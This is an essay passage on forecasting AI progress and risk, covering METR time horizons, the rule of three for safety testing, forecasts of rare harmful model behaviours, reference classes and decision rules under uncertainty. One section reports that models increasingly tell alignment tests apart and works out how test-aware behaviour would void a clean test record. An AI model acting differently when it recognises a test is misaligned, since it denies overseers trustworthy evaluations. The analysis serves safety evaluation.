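Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, so the unadjusted gap is even larger. He also finds that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

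Part of the gap may come from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times skilled programmers, but an expert in the task's field can often finish much sooner. Naam reports estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own experts would take, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might be as long as two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale. The remaining gap would then be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

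Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, 35% of those that involved starting a training run, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. The last figure is strikingly low because benchmarks consist largely of programming, and this was a programming task. The reason may be that benchmark problems are self-contained, whereas an engineer at OpenAI has to fit new code into a large system that other people keep changing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

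Benchmarks can also underestimate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR staff member, describes agents that did better on a very long task in February 2026 than their measured horizons suggested. A single success shows that a measured horizon isn't a strict upper limit, though not how often agents would succeed at such work.

### A gap in level and a gap in growth

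Someone who extends METR's trend can accept that models are worse at real work than at benchmarks but argue that both abilities may still grow at the same rate. If the horizon on real tasks is always 1/33 of the benchmark horizon, it reaches any given length about five doublings later. That is a delay of about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 35 months if they double every seven.

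Naam anticipates this reply and denies that the growth rates are the same. He states that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. OpenAI published figures that seem to point the other way, because agents' success rates on long tasks about doubled between March and October. The two claims are compatible, as we can see by drawing METR's type of curve through the success rates for each month. The last two rows of the table show the results, if the tasks in each group are treated as being of typical length for that group:

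| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Horizon at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

The estimates at 80% are rough because they lie far outside the observed success rates. They suggest that agents became much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. The evidence of growth on long tasks doesn't depend on the curve. In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At those success rates, the length of tasks they could complete had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

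The reply is therefore plausible for work that people can check and redo, where an agent that succeeds half the time is already useful, but much weaker for work that people want to hand over completely. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week at 80% success requires about seven doublings, which would take just over two years at METR's recent rate but about 11 years at the slower rate in the table. Seven months of data from one company can't establish either forecast. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the success rates would understate the progress.

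### A record without disasters

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose farmer feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken had used Laplace's rule of succession after 100 days, it would have given the next meal a probability of 101/102, and it would have been most confident on its last morning. The farmer had always intended to feed the chicken until it was large enough to eat, but the chicken had observed only the days before that point.

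In *Principle of induction*, an extract from the same chapter, Russell notes that a probability always depends on the available data, and that other data might "gravely alter" it. The chicken could have made a better forecast if it had known what happened to older chickens or why farmers keep them. Observing more of its own meals would only have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

A record without AI catastrophes has a similar weakness if the systems in it were unable to cause one. A model that can't break into a power station's computers won't do so, even if it would given the ability, so its clean record is weak evidence about how a later model that can break in will behave.

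### The rule of three

Even if future cases are exactly like past ones, a clean record provides less assurance than people might expect. Suppose each use of a system fails with the same probability p, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest failure rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record, we set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

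n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 such tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system a billion times, the test results are compatible with about 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure per billion uses, developers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

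The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular system is safe enough. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 1 in 20 series of n tests would be free of failures. Laplace's assumption that every failure rate is equally probable at the start turns the result into a probability and gives almost the same bound. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it also gives a best estimate of about 100,000 failures in a billion uses. Someone who already has good evidence that failures are rare can reasonably give a much lower figure, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence rather than from the tests.

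The number of independent tests can be far smaller than the number of tests. If a developer makes 10,000 prompts by changing the names and dates in 50 basic scenarios, and the model's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the developer has run only 50 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6%, or 60 million failures in a billion uses.

### When the bound no longer applies

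The rule of three applies only to the system people tested. A new version has its own failure rate, and the old version's clean record is relevant only to the extent that the two are similar. Developers replace their models every few months and want each new one to do things the last one couldn't, so the improvements that make a model useful for longer jobs can also make older safety tests less relevant. De Finetti's partial exchangeability fits this situation better because it lets the old model's record count as weak evidence about the new one, but someone still has to judge how weak that evidence is.

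The bound also fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In November 2026, METR described an experiment in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. The experiment does not show that recognising an alignment test makes models behave better.

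If models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, most of the test record could be worthless. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes ten times weaker. If it recognises every test, there is no bound at all. Making tests harder to distinguish from real use might solve this problem, but running more tests of the same sort doesn't.

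### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close the model came to failing. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful response to each test query. They could sometimes calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text, and otherwise they sampled many responses. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response will almost certainly look safe if tried once, but knowing its probability is still useful.

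They then studied how the probability for the riskiest query grows as the number of queries increases. Their method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods from records of smaller ones. If p<sub>max</sub>(n) is the typical highest probability among n queries, the forecast takes the form

−ln p<sub>max</sub>(n) = C × n<sup>−α</sup>

where C and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The left-hand side has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries:

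| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful response to the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

Someone who only counted failures would probably have seen none in the first 1,000 queries and had no warning of this increase.

Jones and colleagues successfully forecast the risk of behaviours such as helping users make dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power, for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the measured risk, and were more accurate than a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries. An error of that size would be unacceptable in many kinds of engineering, but a developer can still use the forecasts to tell when a failure too rare to appear in testing will probably appear in use.

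A thousandfold extrapolation from 10,000 tests reaches ten million uses, which is still only a hundredth of a billion. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same population as the tested ones, but some users deliberately search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Developers also have to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so they can't use the method to forecast a kind of failure nobody has thought of. Within those limits, the method is a clear improvement on the rule of three, because it can distinguish a model that nearly failed many times from one that never came close.

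### Disasters that leave no observers

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people underestimate the risk of extinction because they cannot find a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. An investor who studies only surviving companies underestimates the risk of bankruptcy in a similar way. Anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low, so its survival seems to be no evidence of safety. The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). One objection is that people's existence is itself evidence, because it is more probable if the risk is low. Suppose the risk of extinction is either 1% or 50% per century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then about 90% or 0.1%, so survival is about 900 times more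 likely if the risk is low. People who take their existence for granted before comparing the two hypotheses ignore this evidence. Thomas's conclusion is more convincing, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because humanity's long survival is evidence about dangers that existed throughout that time, such as asteroids, and advanced AI did not.

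## Forecasting an event that has no precedent

There are no past cases of advanced AI to count, whereas people can count the centuries in which no asteroid destroyed humanity. To predict when advanced AI will arrive or what it will do, forecasters have to use the record of something else or reason from causes. People who think about AI have argued for years over which approach is better.

### The reference class problem

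A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone groups a new case, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Every case belongs to many classes. An insurer may know the death rates of 50-year-olds, of smokers and of mountaineers, and then receive an application from a 50-year-old mountaineer who smokes. With enough records, the insurer can look up people who fit all three descriptions. That remedy fails for advanced AI, because the class of technologies that match skilled people at most intellectual work has no past members. Forecasters fall back on broader classes:

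| Reference class | What usually happened | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | People adapted, and very few inventions threatened humanity's survival | Earlier inventions left the thinking to their users |
| Predictions of doom | The world did not end | Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction |
| The farming and industrial revolutions | Economic growth became many times faster | There are only two cases |
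| The arrival of a more capable species | Neanderthals and many large animals died out after modern humans arrived | Neanderthals did not design modern humans |

Even a single reference class can give very different base rates, depending on how the gaps between events are measured. Two economic revolutions in about 10,000 years amount to one every 5,000 years, or a 0.2% chance per decade. The economist Robin Hanson instead measured the gaps by economic growth, and estimated that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era before the next began. Output has grown more than a hundredfold since the industrial revolution, so by this measure another revolution could come within decades. Davidson's prior similarly depended on whether he counted a trial as a year or as an increase in research.

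Base rates are useful when the features that define a class correlate with the hidden causes of the outcome. The resemblance between cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, and religious promises of an afterlife is weak evidence against cryonics, because offering a very long life has little to do with whether freezing preserves a brain. The failed predictions of doom are better evidence against an AI catastrophe, because they show that people are prone to believe such predictions. But they justify lowering the probability of a catastrophe once, not again each time a critic mentions another failed prediction.

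### Past cases or causal models

Hanson debated AI in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson preferred generalisations that had already worked in many cases, because a detailed story about a new case can be convincing even if it is wrong. Past revolutions spread through whole economies, so he expected progress in AI to come from many organisations. Yudkowsky thought a single project might get far ahead of the others. He argued that an AI could improve its own design and then use the improved design to find further improvements, whereas farmers and engineers improved their tools but not their own brains. If he is right, this self-improvement would be the most important cause of progress in AI, and the earlier revolutions lacked it.

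For everyday projects, the evidence favours comparison with past cases. People make more accurate predictions of when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they consider how long it took in other years. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks the method needs something like a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. A forecaster looking 20 years ahead may have a hundred possible sets of past cases to compare with, and the choice of set determines the forecast.

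*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a blog post by taw (2009), points out that the findings of climate science seem very reliable if classed as mainstream science, but much less so if classed as politicised science. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky called disputes over which class to use "reference class tennis" and recommended examining the causes at work in the case itself. A later critic objected that this is also a choice of reference class, because it puts AI in the class of things that people predict best by ignoring past cases.

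The objection is fair, because causal models have a track record too. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) points out that many early arguments about AI risk imagined either an idealised agent based on Solomonoff induction or a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules. Neither closely resembles today's systems, which learn from huge amounts of data. Sempere thinks these models are good for coming up with things that could go wrong, but don't show that they will.

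By late 2026, events had not clearly vindicated either Hanson or Yudkowsky. AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is the feedback Yudkowsky described. But METR put the overall acceleration at only about twofold, people still directed the work, and several companies had models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. Yudkowsky's condition for using past cases is still a good one. It rules out a confident base rate for advanced AI as a whole, but allows base rates for parts of a causal model, such as how long companies take to build data centres.

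### "It has never happened"

In *Induction*, Paul Christiano (2013) proposed a way to settle such disputes. He begins with the difficulty of choosing a reference class. The record of all wars suggests that a future war is very unlikely to cause human extinction. A war between nuclear powers is more dangerous than a war in 1500, but earlier wars still provide some evidence.

His method is to have each side state its generalisation as a hypothesis, and then to compare how simple the hypotheses are and how well they explain the record. A hypothesis of complexity K gets a prior proportional to e<sup>−K</sup>, where K is roughly the length of its shortest description. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule then gives

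posterior odds of H₁ to H₂ = e<sup>K₂ − K₁</sup> × P(record | H₁) / P(record | H₂)

Suppose a team hopes to build the first machine with human-level intelligence. A sceptic points out that nobody has ever done it and asks why this team would be different. The sceptic's hypothesis, "it will never happen", is short and fits the record perfectly. The team's hypothesis, that it was not feasible until computers became powerful enough, fits equally well. If the sceptic's hypothesis has complexity 10 and the team's has 12, the odds are e<sup>2</sup> to 1, or about 7 to 1, in the sceptic's favour. Further failures from before computers were powerful enough would not change these odds, because both hypotheses predict them.

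The record does count heavily against some other hypotheses. If the machine had been feasible all along, with a 1% chance of success each year, the probability of 1,000 years of failure would be about 1 in 23,000.

The team's answer weakens the sceptic's argument but doesn't show that the project will succeed. Researchers could have given the same answer in 1965, when computers were far too weak. To show that the machine can be built now, the team needs separate evidence, such as a measured relationship between computing power and performance.

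In Christiano's other example, someone warns that a new technology could cause unprecedented damage, and a sceptic replies that society has survived for many years without such a disaster. If the technology first makes the disaster possible, the years before it existed are no evidence of safety. The relevant record begins when the disaster became possible. Nuclear war between two nuclear-armed countries became possible in about 1949. The 77 years since then without one are evidence of safety, although Laplace's rule still gives a 1/79 chance of one in the next year. For a catastrophe that only advanced AI could cause, the record has not yet begun.

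A sceptic can still argue that many inventions made some disaster possible for the first time, and that most of those disasters never happened. This is a better argument than counting the years without a disaster, but the sceptic again has to choose a reference class, because the inventions must resemble AI in whatever determines the danger.

The two sides may also disagree about which hypothesis is simpler. If the team regards "feasible" as a basic concept and gives its hypothesis a complexity of 10.5, the odds against it fall to about 1.6 to 1. Christiano suggests they then argue about the concept itself, and accept it if it explains enough about the world to justify its complexity. He admits nobody can carry out the full calculation. The method lets the two sides see exactly where they disagree, but it doesn't escape Goodman's problem with "grue".

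### Hume and the end of the world

In 2023, an entrant in an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy used Hume to argue for wide uncertainty about AI risk. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would cause an existential catastrophe is about cause and effect. Hume thought people learn causes from experience, and nobody has any experience of such an AI. The entrant therefore criticised Davidson for imagining a forecaster in isolation, and praised research that tests real systems. Three years later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam similarly argued that forecasters should become "AI empiricists" now that companies have published data on real work.

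The essay also draws on Hume as a historian. His *History of England* traces events to so many circumstances that nobody could have predicted them by reasoning from a few principles. Similarly, no blacksmith in 1450 could have foreseen the semiconductor. In *Of Commerce*, Hume warns people making plans not to connect "too long a chain of consequences together", because something will happen to upset their reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen has likewise mocked nine-part arguments for AI catastrophe. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being right. At 80% per step, the chance is 13%.

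These arguments count against near-certainty of disaster, but they prove less than they seem to. Hume's warning in *Of Commerce* concerns particular plans, and he adds that reasoning about general subjects can hardly be too fine, provided it is sound. People can predict an unprecedented event if they have tested its causes separately. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one of that design, because physicists had measured how its parts would behave. Arguments about advanced AI are weaker because researchers have tested fewer of the steps, not because the outcome is new. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route also underestimates the chance of disaster if several routes lead to it.

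The more important reply is that ignorance counts equally against confident reassurance. "Developers will notice the problem, understand it and fix it in time" is also a chain of claims about systems that nobody has seen. One reader of the essay made the point with a calculation. Suppose someone thinks there is at least a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a probability of catastrophe of at least 5%. Then their probability today must be at least

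0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Someone who gives a lower figure is claiming to know already that the evidence will be reassuring.

"Widening" a forecast of a date means allowing for both earlier and later years. The advice is much less clear for an event that either happens or doesn't. A person who puts the risk at 90% should presumably lower it, and one who puts it at 0.01% should raise it, but Hume's argument doesn't determine where they should meet. They also can't always wait for the experience he recommends. Another reader of the essay concluded that developers should build stronger AI to gather evidence about its dangers, and thought that this would improve humanity's chances of survival. But if the pessimists are right, building it could cause the catastrophe that the evidence was meant to help prevent.

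### Sixty years of AI forecasts

Advanced AI has no precedent, but people have been predicting it for decades, and some of their predictions can be checked. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Many of those dates had already passed. On its own, this record would have suggested that people expect AI too soon.

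Later forecasts had the opposite fault. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters, meaning people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. The table shows the average probabilities they gave to the AI results that occurred:

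| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Faster progress in language models raised all four scores, so the results were not independent. It is fairer to treat them as one large surprise, or perhaps two, than as four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur.

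The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters therefore did not generally underestimate technology.

Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour such rules. It also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the tournament gives little help in deciding whose view of AI catastrophe to trust.

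A few forecasters did much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a 2021 essay, written before ChatGPT existed, in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted much of the next few years of AI. He was wrong about some things, including a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The record is impressive, but people noticed the essay because it turned out well, and the account comes from one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*.

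### Forecasts that lasted a few weeks

Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra then wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she thought her forecast was already much too low. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

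By November, the best public models had a horizon of about 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The change of tasks prevents an exact comparison, and unreleased models may do better. Still, her January forecast now looks close, and her correction looks too large. She had good reasons for the correction, including that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. But METR's estimate for that model was very uncertain, which made it a weak basis for quadrupling her forecast.

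Larger groups have been surprised in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, in which experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

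### The spread of views in 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, expected it by 2050. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the probability of such AI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

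In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use two other milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. They think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

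The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were less hurried in February, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The table also includes a survey of AI researchers from 2023, which Sarma and colleagues discuss:

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
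| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Even odds by 2116 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI | Even odds by 2033 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 50% by 2047, if it happens this century |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

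Differences in definition explain some of this spread. But the AI Futures Project's milestone requires more skill than the panel's, and its forecasters still expect it much sooner. Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, since the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Some forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Researchers expect full automation of labour 69 years after machines outperform people at every task, although such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

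Even if advanced AI arrives late, AI could cause serious harm before then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *AI 2027* scenario had AI surpassing people in 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the longer forecasts as settling that AGI was not coming in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term. But if the earlier forecast was as unreliable as Marcus thought, its revision could hardly justify so much confidence.

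Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding soon moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods had improved. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report, published three months later, to imply that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

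They then tried several methods, most of which gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods rely on the same report or on other data from Anthropic. METR's plausible range for the total acceleration also started as low as 1.3 times. At that value, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times, and much of the surprise would disappear.

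The people who changed their minds are not independent of each other either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small circle; Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married to each other. Christiano now sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. According to Mother Jones, most people even in this circle think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

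### Correcting for past mistakes

Someone who has seen forecasters underestimate AI several times may want to move every forecast earlier. That correction is itself an induction from past errors to future ones, so it also needs a reference class. Forecasts made since 2022 suggest that people underestimate progress, while those from the 1960s suggest the opposite. The recent forecasts are probably the better guide because they concern the current methods of building AI, but preferring them requires a causal judgement about which errors will persist.

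The size of the correction depends on how many independent surprises there have been. Suppose we start out thinking forecasters are equally likely to be accurate, so that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, or biased, so that such events happen half the time. One surprise raises the probability of bias to 83%, and four independent surprises raise it to 99.8%. After one surprise, we should correct a new forecast of 10% to about 43%. These numbers depend on the two hypotheses I chose, but they show why counting four related test scores as four independent surprises would make us too confident in the correction.

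Whether a forecast is too low or too high can also depend on what it measures. The clearest underestimates are in forecasts of benchmark performance, whereas Naam found that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could handle at work. Adjusting both forecasts in the same direction would improve one and make the other worse.

A forecaster who expects to move a predicted date earlier next month should move it today. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, and Mowshowitz criticizes people who changed their forecasts only after METR's report for this. But once they have corrected their forecasts, they have no reason to expect the next revision to go the same way. Cotra's forecasts show the danger of correcting too much.

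In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend did at least as well as the forecasters' combined judgement. This best supports a modest correction, which is that people who usually expect trends to flatten should have a specific reason before predicting that AI benchmark scores will rise more slowly over the next few years. It doesn't support predicting faster progress than the trend, and it is even less useful for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Schurz's meta-induction would give more weight to forecasters with better records, but nobody yet has a record of predicting that event correctly.

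## Deciding before the evidence is complete

Companies and governments can't postpone their decisions about AI until someone has such a record. A government that leaves AI alone because the forecasts are unreliable is still acting on a forecast, whether or not it realizes this, that doing nothing is safe enough for now. To choose well, people need to know how likely a danger must be before it is worth guarding against.

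### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple answer. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe someone who will suffer a loss L if bad weather comes, but can prevent it by taking a precaution that costs C. If the probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs C whatever the weather. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

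p > C/L

Suppose that carrying an umbrella is as unpleasant as losing $1, and getting soaked is as unpleasant as losing $10. It then makes sense to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, even though most such days may be dry. By the same rule, the walker in the first section should leave the mushroom alone, because a 1% chance of death is far above the threshold when avoiding it means only giving up a snack.

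Many precautions prevent only part of the loss. If a precaution prevents a fraction r of it, the threshold rises to C/(rL), so an umbrella that keeps off half the rain is worth carrying only when the chance of rain is above 20%.

A decision can be clear even when the probability is vague. If the chance of a loss is somewhere between 5% and 40%, a precaution with a threshold of 1% is worth taking and one with a threshold of 60% isn't. People need a better estimate only if the threshold lies inside the range. Forecasters who disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive can therefore agree on some precautions with low thresholds. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 of AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals, and the AI Futures Project expects even more capable AI much sooner. Any preparation that is worthwhile at a 10% chance of such AI by 2039 is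 therefore worthwhile under both forecasts.

This doesn't work for every extreme risk. If the possible loss is enormous, the threshold may be one in a million, and nobody can tell whether an unprecedented event is more or less likely than that. A precaution can also create a danger of its own. If it adds a probability s of an equally large loss, it is worth taking only if

rp > C/L + s

For example, a country that slows down its AI developers might make an accident less likely but also help a less careful rival get ahead. When C is tiny compared with L, the decision depends on whether the precaution removes more risk than it adds. Rough estimates of these two amounts can easily overlap.

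### What waiting is worth

People who can't decide often wait for more evidence. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss rule to the choice between acting now and waiting. In its main example, the organiser of a Saturday event can cancel on Thursday, or wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and pay more if they cancel then.

Suppose cancelling on Thursday costs $1,500, bad weather at the event costs $10,000, and Thursday's forecast gives a 30% chance of it. These numbers and those in the table are invented:

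| Possible forecasts on Friday | Cost of cancelling on Friday | Average cost of waiting | Best choice on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 80% | $2,000 | $1,000 | Wait |
| 25% or 35% | $2,000 | $2,000 | Cancel |
| 5% or 80% | $4,000 | $1,667 | Cancel |

In the first row, Friday's forecast has a one-in-three chance of being 80%, in which case the organiser cancels. Otherwise the event goes ahead with a 5% chance of bad weather. In the second row, the organiser would cancel after either forecast, because both are above the 20% threshold, so waiting only adds $500 to the cost. In the third row, the information could change the decision, but it comes too late to be worth the higher price.

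Waiting also makes sense only if it keeps the options open. Jewson and colleagues mention a local government that could build a flood defence now or wait for better projections of sea level. Waiting leaves the coast unprotected, but the government may be able to build a defence now and improve it later. An AI company that keeps a model private can still release it next year, but it can't take back the model's files once it has published them for anyone to download.

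Fast growth makes waiting more dangerous. As another invented example, suppose a process stands at 1 unit today, does serious harm when it reaches 64, and takes 12 months to bring under control. The last safe moment to start depends on how fast it doubles:

| Doubling time | Harm begins | Latest start | Level at the latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 36 | Month 24 | 16 |
| 4 months | Month 24 | Month 12 | 8 |
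| 2 months | Month 12 | Now | 1 |

Suppose officials don't know whether the doubling time is two months or six. Four months of measurements would show which, because the process would grow fourfold in one case and by about 60% in the other. But if the doubling time turned out to be two months, the officials would have only eight months left for a response that takes 12. They could avoid this by preparing while they measure. If preparation cut the response time to six months, they could wait for the measurements and still act in time.

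### When no single probability seems right

These examples assume that people can assign probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A roulette player faces risk, while someone wondering how advanced AI will change world politics faces Knightian uncertainty. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes a broader definition of "deep uncertainty" that covers cases where people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how good the outcomes would be.

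Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why one number may not capture this. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. If they had a single probability for red in the second urn, it would have to be below 50% to explain their choice when red wins and above 50% to explain it when black wins.

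One alternative is to use a set of probabilities. If the same option is best under every probability in the set, the choice is clear. If not, we can apply a worst-case rule, which means finding each option's highest expected loss across the set and choosing the option for which it is lowest. Suppose a $20 precaution would prevent a $100 loss, and the probabilities of that loss range from 5% to 40%. At 40%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $40, so we would take the precaution. Under a more permissive rule, we may choose any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Either choice is then allowed, because doing nothing has an expected loss of only $5 at 5%.

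The worst-case rule is attractive when one option firmly limits the damage. But it gives the most extreme member all the influence, even if the danger is negligible according to every other member. It also helps little when every option could end in catastrophe.

### The argument against a best guess

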